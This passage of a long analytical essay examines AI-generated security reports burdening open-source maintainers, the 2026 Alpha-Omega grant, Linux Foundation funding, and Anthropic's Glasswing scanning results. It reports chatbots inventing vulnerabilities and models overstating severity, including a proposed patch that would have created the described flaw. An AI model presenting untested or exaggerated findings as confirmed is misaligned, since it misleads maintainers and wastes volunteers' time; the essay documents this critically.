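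If chatbots had refused to look for vulnerabilities, that would have stopped some slop, but maintainers would have lost a useful tool for checking their own code. Maintainers and people who submit slop ask for the same thing, so the company that runs the chatbot usually cannot tell them apart. It also cannot see what happens to the answer once the user copies it into a form on another company's website.

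Reducing the number of invented flaws would have done less harm to honest users. A tool can compile the program and try the supposed attack before presenting a finding, or mark the finding as untested. General notices that a chatbot may make mistakes evidently didn't deter the people who wrote to curl. Better checking would have helped sincere beginners most, but it would not have stopped anyone willing to fake a debugger transcript, and in 2023 and 2024 many products couldn't run a program as large as curl.

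The improvement that Kroah-Hartman noticed in early 2026 suggests that the model makers were able to fix part of the problem. He could not explain the change, but the obvious guess is that the models and the tools around them got better. If so, the companies reduced the number of false reports by improving their products, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway, though this does not show that they could have done it two years earlier.

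The funders had warnings well before the grant. Stenberg began complaining publicly more than two years before it. Larson's warning followed in December 2024, when Alpha-Omega was paying his salary and employees of Microsoft, Google and AWS made up most of its leadership team. These companies were funding one of the first people to describe the problem, and could have paid for help with triage about fifteen months sooner. Through Alpha-Omega, they kept paying for security engineers and audits in the meantime, but help aimed specifically at AI-generated reports came only after the curl bounty had closed and Node.js had restricted who could send it reports.

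None of the measures the funders announced in March 2026 would change how a chatbot answers someone who asks it to find a flaw. The money and tools were for the people who receive the reports. The critics fairly complain that the companies offered to help clear up the reports but did not promise to do anything about how people produce them. It is less certain how many reports such a promise would have prevented, since people can use downloadable models and some senders lie.

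Maintainers also disagree somewhat about how much damage false reports did. In the same conversation, Kroah-Hartman recalled that the kernel's developers had found the slop "kind of funny" and said "it didn't really worry us". The kernel has many experienced developers who can spot a worthless report quickly. At curl, where one person works full time, Stenberg compared similar reports to an attack. A company that judged the problem by the largest projects could have underestimated it.

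### Whether they profited from it

A few thousand slop reports, many of them probably written with free chatbots, would bring the funders almost no revenue relative to their size. The funders also use open source software throughout their businesses, so they suffer when its maintainers are too busy to fix real flaws.

In the better version of this charge, an AI company collects a subscription, its user gets a report within minutes, and a maintainer who had no part in the transaction loses an afternoon to the report. Economists call this kind of harm to a third party an externality, and the usual remedy is to make those who cause it pay. On that view, the grant is a late and partial payment of a debt. Rudra welcomes the money and asks for more, which fits this reading.

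A harsher reading is that the companies gain twice, first by selling tools that create the work and then by selling tools that relieve it. When a kernel developer thanked Meta in August 2026 for paying for AI review of code changes, one commenter on social media called that sort of help a protection racket. Meta did not contribute to the grant, but AWS and Google had similarly promoted their own products alongside it. However, a protection racket involves threatening damage in order to sell protection, and there is no evidence that any of the funders intended to harm maintainers.

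### GitHub's double position

GitHub sells Copilot, which writes code, and also runs the site where many projects receive the results. It can see when a new account sends similar text to dozens of projects in an afternoon, and it decides what tools maintainers have for dealing with that account. Companies that only make models cannot see where a user sends a chatbot's answer. It is therefore easier to argue that GitHub could have limited the flood than that Anthropic or OpenAI could have.

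Its responsibility is clearest for pull requests. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reported that maintainers regarded 25% of incoming pull requests as AI slop. The same survey found that AI had halved the time it takes to write open source code. According to Developpez.com's *L'IA générative réduit de moitié le temps de codage open source*, 59% of maintainers in the survey had seen contributions increase. The 25% figure is an estimate for projects wherever they are hosted, and it does not cover vulnerability reports, the problem the grant was supposed to address.

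Maintainers disagree about what they want done. Runtime's *AI slop is overwhelming open source* describes two projects that tried and failed to manage a flood of AI contributions. By September, LeMagIT's *Open source* (2026) found maintainers split between those who refuse AI contributions altogether and those who think it is too late to go back, with a growing number using AI to sort what comes in. The article also raises a longer-term worry that projects may struggle to find new reviewers if a good contribution no longer shows that its sender understands the code. A single site-wide rule from GitHub would suit only some of these projects, so it makes more sense to let each project set its own controls.

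GitHub already had a private channel for vulnerability reports, and its March 2026 promise to improve it was sensible but late. GitHub also has a good defence against the charge that it let the best-known floods happen. Almost all of the slop reports to curl, and the burst that overwhelmed Node.js that winter, came through HackerOne, where GitHub didn't control who could submit reports.

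## Whether the grant was public relations, and how small it was

The Stack contrasted the $12.5 million grant with donors "worth trillions". The donors' annual spending is a better basis for comparison, because a company's market value is not money it can give away.

### The grant and the donors' own spending

The closest public measure of AI investment is capital spending, which is what a company pays for land, buildings and equipment that it will use for years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amazon expected to spend $200 billion over the year and Google $175 billion to $185 billion, and it estimates Microsoft's figure at $140 billion or more. The whole grant was about 0.0024% of the combined total of at least $515 billion, or one dollar in every 41,000.

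The companies later raised their plans. By the end of October Amazon expected $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion and Microsoft $170 billion. Against a total of roughly $590 billion, the grant shrinks to 0.0021%, or one dollar in 47,000. The increase since January, about $70 billion, would pay for the grant 5,600 times over. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion since July because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and that delay alone involved 400 times as much money as all the donors gave. (The combined forecast of $720 billion to $740 billion in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) is higher because it includes Meta, which did not contribute.)

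These percentages slightly overstate what Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave, because part of the $12.5 million came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not in Fitzgerald's tally. If the five corporate groups gave equal shares, the three companies together gave $7.5 million, or about 0.0013% of their capital spending. AWS is known to have given $2.5 million, which equals about six minutes of Amazon's capital spending at the October rate, or 57 cents for someone who spends $50,000 a year.

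Not all of this spending is for AI. South (2026) notes in *3 Cloud Giants Are Pouring Billions Into AI* that it covers land and power as well as AI chips, and comes years before any revenue. Amazon's total also includes warehouses, and some of the new servers will run ordinary websites and databases. The exact split makes little difference to the comparison, because even if only half the money went on AI, the grant would be about 0.004% of that half. Capital spending also leaves out most salaries and running costs, so it misses some of what the companies spend on AI.

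A better reason for caution is that the companies expect to earn back what they spend on AI. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) called that spending "monstrous" but found strong demand for AI. In *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, Miller (2026) reported fast growth in the cloud businesses that the spending supports. A gift brings in no revenue of this kind, so nobody would expect a company to give as much as it invests. The comparison still shows that the donors could have given far more with little effect on their finances.

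### The grant and the work

If a maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour, the grant buys 125,000 hours, enough to employ about 60 people full time for a year. Many maintainers work unpaid, but a project that had to hire a security engineer would probably pay at least that rate. Robinson suggested that each report takes two to eight hours to check, so the grant would pay for checking roughly 15,600 to 62,500 reports.

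The grant would be a huge sum for a single project. In the first half of January 2026, curl received reports at a rate of about 450 a year, and checking that many would cost $90,000 to $360,000. The grant could cover a year of this work at roughly 35 to 140 projects with a similar number of reports.

The grant comes to very little per project when divided among all those it was meant to help. Alpha-Omega's target is 10,000 projects, which works out at $1,250 each. That pays for twelve and a half hours of checking reports, enough for six easy ones or one hard one. In the press release, Alpha-Omega co-founder Michael Winser spoke of helping "the hundreds of thousands of projects that power our world". OpenSSF scores 500,000 projects each month on how critical they are, and an equal division among those would give each $25, enough for a quarter of an hour. These figures cover only checking,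 and a true report also needs a fix, an advisory and a new release.

If the grant is repayment for harm, as one version of the critics' argument implies, it should be compared with the cost of the false reports already sent. Nobody has counted those reports, but the money would pay for checking at least 15,600, and curl, the most famous target, had received only 477 reports of every kind in more than five years to late 2024. By March 2026 the donors had quite possibly given more than all the false reports had cost in checking time, leaving aside delayed fixes and exhausted volunteers. But the money did not go to the people who had borne that cost, and the foundation did not offer to pay anyone for hours already lost.

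Alpha-Omega had good reason to be pleased with the amount. The Linux Foundation valued Alpha-Omega's earlier grants at over $20 million in total, so the new funding was more than half as much as Alpha-Omega had given out in four years. It was also more than twice what OpenSSF reported investing in critical projects during 2025.

| Compared with | Amount | The grant as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
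| Capital spending of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2026, as expected in January | at least $515 billion | 0.0024% |
| The same, as expected in October | about $590 billion | 0.0021% |
| A year of checking reports at 100 projects as busy as curl | $9 million to $36 million | 35% to 139% |
| All earlier Alpha-Omega grants | over $20 million | about 60% |
| Alpha-Omega's yearly budget | over $7 million | nearly 180% |

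The grant looks tiny or large depending on what it is compared with, because open source security has had so little money. Amazon invests the same amount every half hour, yet it can change what Alpha-Omega is able to do for a year. The donors' capital spending shows that they could obviously afford to give more, and Alpha-Omega's past grants show how much it can expand. Whether the grant is enough depends only on the cost of the work, which depends heavily on how many projects one thinks the grant should serve.

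A gift can be serious even if it is this small relative to the donors' wealth, though critics who cite that wealth tend to assume otherwise. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave Alpha-Omega 0.1% of their 2026 capital spending, it would receive about $590 million, more than 80 years of its present budget, and would struggle to find enough qualified people to spend it on. A grant of $125 million is easier to imagine. It would pay for ten times as many hours as the actual grant and come to only 0.02% of the three companies' capital spending.

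The lack of any promise to repeat the grant seems a more serious fault than its size. Alpha-Omega has had its best results when it paid for staff, and a security engineer needs a salary every year. A smaller sum guaranteed for ten years might do more for a project than $12.5 million with no stated duration.

### Publicity or help

The donors wanted attention. Eight of the eleven people quoted in the foundation's press release worked for them, and the only maintainer quoted, Kroah-Hartman, is a Linux Foundation Fellow, as It's FOSS mentioned. Still, companies advertise useful gifts as well as useless ones, and the donors' motives are hard to know from outside. More useful questions are whether the money was new, whether maintainers control it, whether anyone publishes the results, and whether it steers projects towards the donors' own products. On the available evidence, the grant was real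 help, but the donors kept much of the control over it and used it to promote their products.

Some of the money was probably not new. AWS called the whole $12.5 million "additional", and *GitHub backs Alpha-Omega with fresh open source funds* (Lagonsin, 2026) described it as fresh money. But AWS, Google and Microsoft had been paying for Alpha-Omega's work for years, and three shares of $2.5 million make $7.5 million, close to Alpha-Omega's yearly budget. Plausibly, these three paid roughly their usual contribution, and the real increase was about $5 million from Anthropic and OpenAI. "Additional" could also mean that all five paid on top of what they had already planned. The donors could settle the question by publishing what each gives every year.

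Even if the grant was a renewal, it helped, because Alpha-Omega would have had to shrink without it. But if the companies would have paid anyway, the grant wasn't a response to the flood of reports.

Maintainers don't control who gets a grant, though they have some control over how they use one. Alpha-Omega now lists seven people on its leadership team. Two work for Microsoft, two for AWS and one for Google. The others are Winser and Mirko Swillus, who previously led the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public programme that pays for open source work. None of the seven works for Anthropic or OpenAI, so the newest donors have less say than the old ones.

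The arrangement is deliberate. Alpha-Omega (2024) described the three older donors as its "continuing stakeholders" and credited its success partly to "efficient decision making". Several members of the team have also worked on open source projects themselves. Bob Callaway of Google co-founded Sigstore, a project for proving where software comes from, and Tom Callaway of AWS contributes to Fedora, a version of Linux. But the team's members work for the donors, and no project that receives reports elected them.

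Maintainers have more influence after they apply. Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* describes a process that takes one quarter. A project submits a short form in the first month, writes a work plan with someone from Alpha-Omega in the second, and gets a decision and the money in the third. The project proposes its own outcomes and how to measure them. Alpha-Omega promises not to fill the agreement with deadlines, although any further funding depends on "meaningful progress". This is reasonably respectful of people who know their own code best, but it also takes up their time. Grantees write public monthly reports, attend monthly meetings and produce three blog posts over the life of the grant. That may be manageable for a foundation with staff, but it is a lot for a volunteer who already lacks the time to read security reports.

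Alpha-Omega's published results are better than the critics allow. It has issued a report for every year since 2022, and its *2024 Grantee Outcomes by Investment* (2025) covers that year's work grant by grant. By autumn 2026 it had also posted security audits and an account of how Drupal, a system for building websites, had handled 256 AI-assisted advisories in five months. GitHub reported that earlier rounds of its separate fund had led to 191 new CVE entries and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords and keys. Organisations like to publish their successes, so the failures are better evidence. Alpha-Omega admitted that it had missed its goals for small projects in 2024, which one would not expect from a body that exists for show. To judge the March money by itself, though, a reader would need to know which work it paid for and what would have happened without it.

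Suspicion seems most justified when it concerns the donors' own products. In its post about the grant, AWS wrote that its contribution would help to "extend the power of AI across the broader open source ecosystem", a few lines after describing the AI services it sells. In the press release, Mark Ryland of AWS promised maintainers "not just funding, but the right tools and expertise", and Kotsovinos of Google said that security needed "more than just capital".

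GitHub gives more than 280,000 maintainers free use of its platform and security tools, and the $12.5 million doesn't include any of that. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the grant was small, since a tool that saves a maintainer three hours per report may be worth more than a cheque. But the companies that decide which tools are "right" have an obvious interest in that decision.

GitHub's own fund is the clearest case of steering projects toward a funder's products. Its published terms give each project ten dollars in Azure credits for every dollar in cash. The credits presumably cost Microsoft less than their face value. A project that moves its automated tests to Azure will also have to start paying, or move again, when the credits run out.

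The $12.5 million itself shows much less sign of this. Alpha-Omega's instructions do not require applicants to use a donor's product, or to use AI at all, and they largely leave the choice of methods to the project. But Alpha-Omega's three objectives for the new money all concern AI tools, and the donors make many of the best ones. A campaign to teach 100,000 maintainers to use such tools will turn some of them into customers even if nobody at Alpha-Omega recommends a brand. That can still be a good deal for the maintainers if the tools work and remain affordable.

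### How the charge spread to the Linux Foundation

In April and May 2026 the criticism shifted from the donors to the foundation. Much of it appeared on Techrights, which Schestowitz runs along with Tux Machines, so agreement between the two sites is not independent support. In May he broadened Techrights's April charge against Microsoft, claiming that the foundation is a "Pay-to-Say For-Profit Marketing Company" financially controlled by people with a stake in AI. He also attacked Zemlin personally, which has no bearing on the argument.

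The Linux Foundation's *Membership Agreement* (2020) describes the foundation as a "nonprofit mutual benefit corporation". Such an organisation exists mainly to serve its members, as a trade association does, whereas a charity has to serve the public. The foundation's members are mostly companies. Schestowitz would have had a stronger case if he had started with this structure, since an organisation can favour its members without anyone taking a bribe.

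One of the mailing list messages that he reproduced contains a more precise worry about the formula OpenSSF uses to rank critical projects. Akira Urushibata noted that whoever runs the formula chooses the factors and their weights. He had not found the foundation's choices published and guessed, without offering evidence, that it had adjusted them until Linux came out near the top. Even so, Alpha-Omega may never contact a project that the ranking misses.

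An OSNews article does not discuss the security grant, but it links the foundation's AI funding to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who works for the foundation. It counts six of the twelve Platinum members, the highest tier, as AI companies or heavy investors in AI: Google, Huawei, Facebook, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM/Red Hat. It adds Samsung, which profits from selling hardware to the industry, and Anthropic, a member of the Gold tier below. The author concludes that "a large chunk" of the foundation's money comes from companies desperate to sell AI to a sceptical public. He does not accuse Torvalds outright, but implies that this money may have influenced Torvalds's recent defence of using AI in work on Linux.

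### What the companies pay and what they get

The membership fees in the OSNews article are close to the official ones. The foundation's 2020 agreement sets them at $500,000 a year for Platinum, $100,000 for Gold, and $5,000 to $20,000 for Silver, depending on the number of employees. OSNews gives $25,000 as the top Silver fee, which may reflect a later increase. In February 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) listed thirteen Platinum members, one more than OSNews counted. Google and Microsoft were the only grant donors among them.

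These fees alone do not support the phrase "a large chunk". The seven Platinum members that OSNews connects with AI pay a total of $3.5 million a year, and Anthropic pays another $100,000. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* forecasts income of $311.3 million for that year, so the eight companies' basic membership fees make up about 1.2% of it. All thirteen Platinum fees total $6.5 million, or about 2%.

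OSNews may still be right, because companies pay the foundation in other ways. The foundation expected $133.3 million from memberships and donations in 2025, about 43% of its income. Basic fees from its nearly 2,000 members could not add up to that much, even if every Silver member paid the maximum. Much of the rest must come from donations and from separate fees for joining the smaller foundations it hosts. Google belongs to 39 of these. The foundation also expected $83.6 million from services to projects and $58.6 million from event tickets and sponsorship, and companies presumably pay a good part of both. The annual report does not break the totals down by payer, so neither OSNews nor its opponents can work out the AI companies' real share. The security grant equals about 9% of a year's income from memberships and donations, which is enough for the foundation to want to keep the donors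 happy.

The Linux Foundation states openly that some of these fees give members influence. In February it announced that Google's Platinum membership came with a board seat. The Agentic AI Foundation, its home for AI agent standards, offered its highest tier for $350,000. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page, this tier brings a guaranteed board seat, full voting rights, and a say over strategy and budget. The Stack named AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that paid. All five corporate groups behind the grant therefore help to run a neighbouring part of the Linux Foundation. They are also founding members of Akrites, another security initiative, which the Linux Foundation launched with nineteen companies and the Rust Foundation.

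The donors' employees hold a minority of seats on the foundation's board. The foundation's report for 2025 lists 23 directors, of whom one works for Google, one for Microsoft and one for OpenAI. The chair, Nithya Ruff, was director of Amazon's open source office in April 2025, according to the OpenChain Project (2025), so the donors' employees may hold four seats. Most of the other directors also work for technology companies, several of which have large AI businesses. The foundation's report lists AWS as a Silver member, so fees are not the only route to influence.

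All of this is consistent with ordinary industry collaboration, but also with the early stages of capture by industry. Better evidence of capture would be a decision in which the foundation sided with its donors against a project's interests, and none of the critics has produced one. The closest example is the evasive wording of the March press release, but the foundation also included Kroah-Hartman's blunter remark in it.

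OSNews readers argued at length over its article. One accused Torvalds of reversing his opinion of AI after a "multi-million dollar deal", the creation of the Agentic AI Foundation, and claimed that he benefited most from it, but offered no evidence that he gained anything. Another quoted Torvalds from two years earlier, when he complained about the hype and planned to ignore AI for the time being, but predicted that within five years people would see which uses were real. On this reading, he waited as he had said he would, then decided the tools had become useful. Others called the article innuendo and pointed out that he had been similarly practical about Rust, which many kernel developers disliked.

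The change in the tools is probably a better explanation than the money. Stenberg does not work for the foundation and has complained about AI reports more loudly than most, yet his project has also made good use of what AI tools find.

One reader called the foundation "massively overfunded" and claimed that it could survive for decades on its savings while projects that every Linux system relies on had almost nothing. The forecasts for 2025 lend little support to the claim about savings. They show a surplus of $26.5 million, which would cover less than five weeks of the foundation's spending, though they do not include its reserves. The complaint about neglected projects is more persuasive, and other readers wanted the foundation to give more to projects such as the encryption tools OpenSSL and GnuPG. Another reader thought that large technology companies should pay because they benefit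 most from open source, and that some unwelcome influence was unavoidable as long as no law made them contribute.

Ruff, the chair, gave a similar defence in the annual report, writing that among contributors to open source "it's the enterprises that carry the most water". In the same report Zemlin described the foundation as a neutral place for companies to agree on shared standards, and announced that it had reorganised its own operations for an "AI-first future". The report predates the security grant, so the grant cannot have bought the foundation's enthusiasm for AI. But companies that sell AI had already been paying membership fees for years, and one of the more undecided OSNews readers thought the fees were "a thumb on the scale", even if the companies had never asked Torvalds for anything.

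## From false reports to real ones, many from the funders' own tools

Nine days after the Linux Foundation announced the grant, The Register published Kroah-Hartman's remarks about the switch from slop to real findings. His remarks made much of the argument about slop out of date. "Now we have real reports," he said in the passage that Willison reproduces, and he thought this was true of all open source projects. He dated the change to late February, about three weeks before the grant, so the nature of the burden was already changing when the donors offered to relieve it.

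### What maintainers noticed

In mid-April, LWN (2026) described the same change at several projects, under the heading "A flood of useful security reports". Two months after his complaints at FOSDEM, Stenberg was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports that he called "really good". The kernel's security team had brought in more maintainers to handle the reports. LWN gave these accounts more weight than the AI companies' claims because the maintainers probably had no financial reason to praise the tools.

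LWN reported 6,243 new CVE numbers across all software in March 2026, a monthly record. The kernel accounted for 64 in January, 191 in February and 171 in March. The jump in February fits Kroah-Hartman's date, but a CVE number only records a confirmed flaw, not whether AI found it or how many false reports arrived alongside it.

By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Its bug bounty had led to 87 in almost seven years. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. Over the previous few months, curl had received hundreds of reports, all made with some help from AI, and he found this "high volume, high quality" combination much harder to deal with than the slop.

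The kernel's developers, who had never really worried about slop, seem to have found the same. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported that Kroah-Hartman shared a graph in September showing a steep rise in kernel CVEs. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". Real reports are harder on them than false ones because somebody has to fix each flaw.

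### How the tools improved

From about autumn 2025, a few months after Stenberg said that curl had never had a valid AI-assisted report, engineers at the security company Aisle used their AI tools to check curl's code and reported what they found. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits them with finding 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group has found in the project. He had "nothing but positive experiences" working with Aisle, whose engineers also contributed several dozen code changes. Aisle did not contribute to the grant. Its success came from skilled people as well as software, so AI-assisted reports could be welcome even while most were slop.

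Newer models need much less skill from the person using them. According to LWN, Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, found in 2024 that language models could spot real problems in small test programs, but only with a lot of guidance. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 flaws, a figure AWS cited when it wrote about the grant. Outsiders could not check the figure at the time because Anthropic was still triaging the flaws with maintainers.

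At a conference in March, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how simple it had become to find vulnerabilities with an AI model. A short script goes through a project's files one at a time, prompting the model to find a vulnerability as a player in a hacking competition, with the file's name as a hint, and to save the most serious flaw it finds. Older models could not find real flaws with so little help. Carlini said that other AI companies were seeing the same thing, and he expected models that anyone can download to catch up in about six months.

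Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in a test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Somebody who knows nothing about a project can run Carlini's script, just as a beginner could once ask a chatbot for a bug, but the answer is now often right. Models still sometimes invent things, so a person has to check every result. Carlini's team had more than 500 potentially exploitable kernel crashes awaiting human review. A blogger quoted in LWN's *Brief items* (2026) had asked whether projects would "be able to keep up" once the reports were real.

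### Project Glasswing

Three weeks after the grant, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous to release. The partners Zemlin lists include the Linux Foundation, three of the grant's donors (AWS, Google and Microsoft), and other companies such as Apple, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing. It also gave $1.5 million in cash to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used projects, on top of the $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. On paper, the credits are worth up to 25 times as much as the cash. They can be spent only on Anthropic's models, and large companies share them with volunteers. The worry about donors steering projects towards their own products therefore applies more strongly to Glasswing than to the March grant.

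In August Anthropic set up a fund with another $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects, according to SecurityWeek. TNW (2026) reported that the grants would pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating more of that work, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Anthropic had evidently accepted by then that fixing flaws was harder than finding them.

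Zemlin had been more hopeful in April, when he called Glasswing a "win-win" that could greatly reduce the security burden on maintainers. He based this partly on the models' ability to write patches. Zemlin wrote that Kroah-Hartman had been sceptical at first but later told him some of the AI patches were "pretty good".

The first results came on 22 May. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but rated only 1,094 as high or critical, so nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

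### How a finding is checked before anyone sends it

Anthropic pays six outside firms to validate findings. A firm first tries to reproduce the flaw, generally by running the software with the input that is supposed to trigger it. If the flaw is real, the firm grades its severity again, someone checks whether a fix already exists, and the firm writes a report for the maintainers.

Slop reports were sent without anyone reproducing the flaw. Neither the WebSocket report nor the HTTP/3 report to curl would have passed this check. It also moves work from the volunteer back to the sender's side, which restores something like the old bargain Stenberg described at FOSDEM.

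On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that 94.2% of checked findings (6,009 of 6,376) were valid. But Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it (*About this dashboard*, 2026). An outside firm can confirm that a program crashes, but the maintainers have to decide whether the crash counts as a vulnerability, because that depends on what the project promises to protect its users from.

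Many findings no longer go through this check. By early October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans projects that sign up. Its automated reports leave much of the sorting to maintainers, which VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by 2 November, through OSS Scanner and earlier work, and had sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. Some maintainers had asked to receive them unchecked.

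curl joined the service at the end of October. On 5 November it received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdict on the 45:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described something real, which is close to the rate Anthropic claims for checked findings, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities, though curl had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity flaw. He added that the project might reconsider taking part if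 the findings stayed so trivial.

### What the change does to the criticism

In March the critics' causal argument depended on strangers using the donors' chatbots carelessly. Glasswing makes the link much more direct, at least for Anthropic. Its own staff now choose which projects to scan, run the model, and arrange for the reports to be sent, so Anthropic can't blame an irresponsible user or claim not to know what happens to its model's output. It also controls the pace, and it admitted in its May update that several maintainers were short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

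The word "slop" doesn't fit these reports well, though, and they do a different kind of harm. Unlike slop, which only takes up a maintainer's time, a valid report describes a flaw that was already in the code, and fixing it protects everyone who uses the software. Critics can still object to how fast the reports arrive, how seriously they exaggerate the danger, and who has to do the work.

Anthropic's own reports are also a small part of the total. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of all those published that year. Aisle has found far more in curl than Anthropic has. Many other people who send valid reports presumably use the donors' models, but nobody has counted them, so the share of valid reports produced with those models is as uncertain as the share of slop.

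Sometimes the maintainers run the tools themselves. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), Stenberg wrote on 24 August that neither Anthropic's Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. Aisle sent 29 reports by the next day, and six of its findings became CVEs. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but it quotes Stenberg's public posts. Maintainers who run a scan themselves can schedule it for a quiet week, which they can't do when hundreds of outsiders are scanning the same code.

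### The gap between finding and fixing

In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger. By 2 November, the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed, while 4,866 more had gone to maintainers. Because the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that fixes had "stalled".

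Anthropic's most recent dashboard, from the same date, gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the 217 are those of the 629 that the ledger marks as "fixed". The larger number includes every patch that maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report. Garrity himself noted in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), that the dashboard showed 421. By that measure, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in about two months, so fixing had not stalled.

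Garrity also seems to have misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates, which he took as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic uses the label for a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another of its own. This also reflects poorly on Anthropic, since it admits that it had already reported many of these duplicates to maintainers.

The fairest comparison is between Anthropic's own totals at two dates. The earlier totals are in Openwall's public archive of security discussions (Openwall, 2026).

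| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because more than half of the reports were added to the ledger after early September, and maintainers will decide some flaws are not worth fixing.

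Inflated severity ratings make the queue harder to manage. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. A volunteer with one free evening cannot rely on Claude's rating to pick the most urgent report.

Companies have fixed flaws much faster than open source maintainers. In May, Anthropic said people had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks since it launched a scanning tool for business customers. Open source maintainers had patched less than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributed the difference to businesses repairing their own code, while open source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The businesses' flaws may also have been easier to fix, but the contrast suggests that the main shortage is of people with the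 time and authority to make changes.

Checking findings more carefully before reporting them might also help. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it sent to 15 projects. It sent about eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's average. KIberblick attributes its fix rate to the checks it makes before reporting. Fifteen projects are a small sample, though, and KIberblick may have chosen responsive ones.

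AI can do some of the repair work. Many of the reports curl received in November came with a suggested patch, but Stenberg found that most fixes still took human effort. Results in the kernel are mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But a reviewer of the kernel's memory management code stepped down because of time wasted on slop patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

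### The code that Linux removed

Some kernel developers responded to the reports by proposing to delete the code in question. *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports*, LinuxBot's 22 April copy of an LWN item, described proposals to remove old network drivers, amateur radio support and ISDN, a system for digital telephone lines. The developers said the amateur radio code had long attracted bug reports and nobody had stepped up to help with the influx of AI-generated ones. They wanted it out of the kernel "to protect our sanity".

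Torvalds merged the removals that week, according to Slashdot's *Linux Drops ISDN Subsystem and Other Old Network Drivers*. Vanek counts 138,161 deleted lines in *Linux 7.1 is yanking ham radio, ISDN, and ATM*. By June, Linux had also dropped support for AppleTalk, an old Apple networking system, according to Privacy Guides' *Linux Removes Support for Legacy AppleTalk Protocol in Response to AI Patches* (2026). In August, Kroah-Hartman proposed deleting a 1999 driver after AI agents began to probe it, according to It's FOSS's *Nobody Touched This Linux Driver for Years*. The manufacturer had discontinued the hardware in 2021.

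The kernel developers complained that there were too many reports and nobody to handle them, whereas Vanek calls the reports "bogus" and Techrights blamed slop. Perhaps nobody knows how many of the reports were true. When asked whether there were outstanding security reports against the deleted code, kernel developer Thorsten Leemhuis replied that they might just be reports of possible flaws that nobody cared enough to check.

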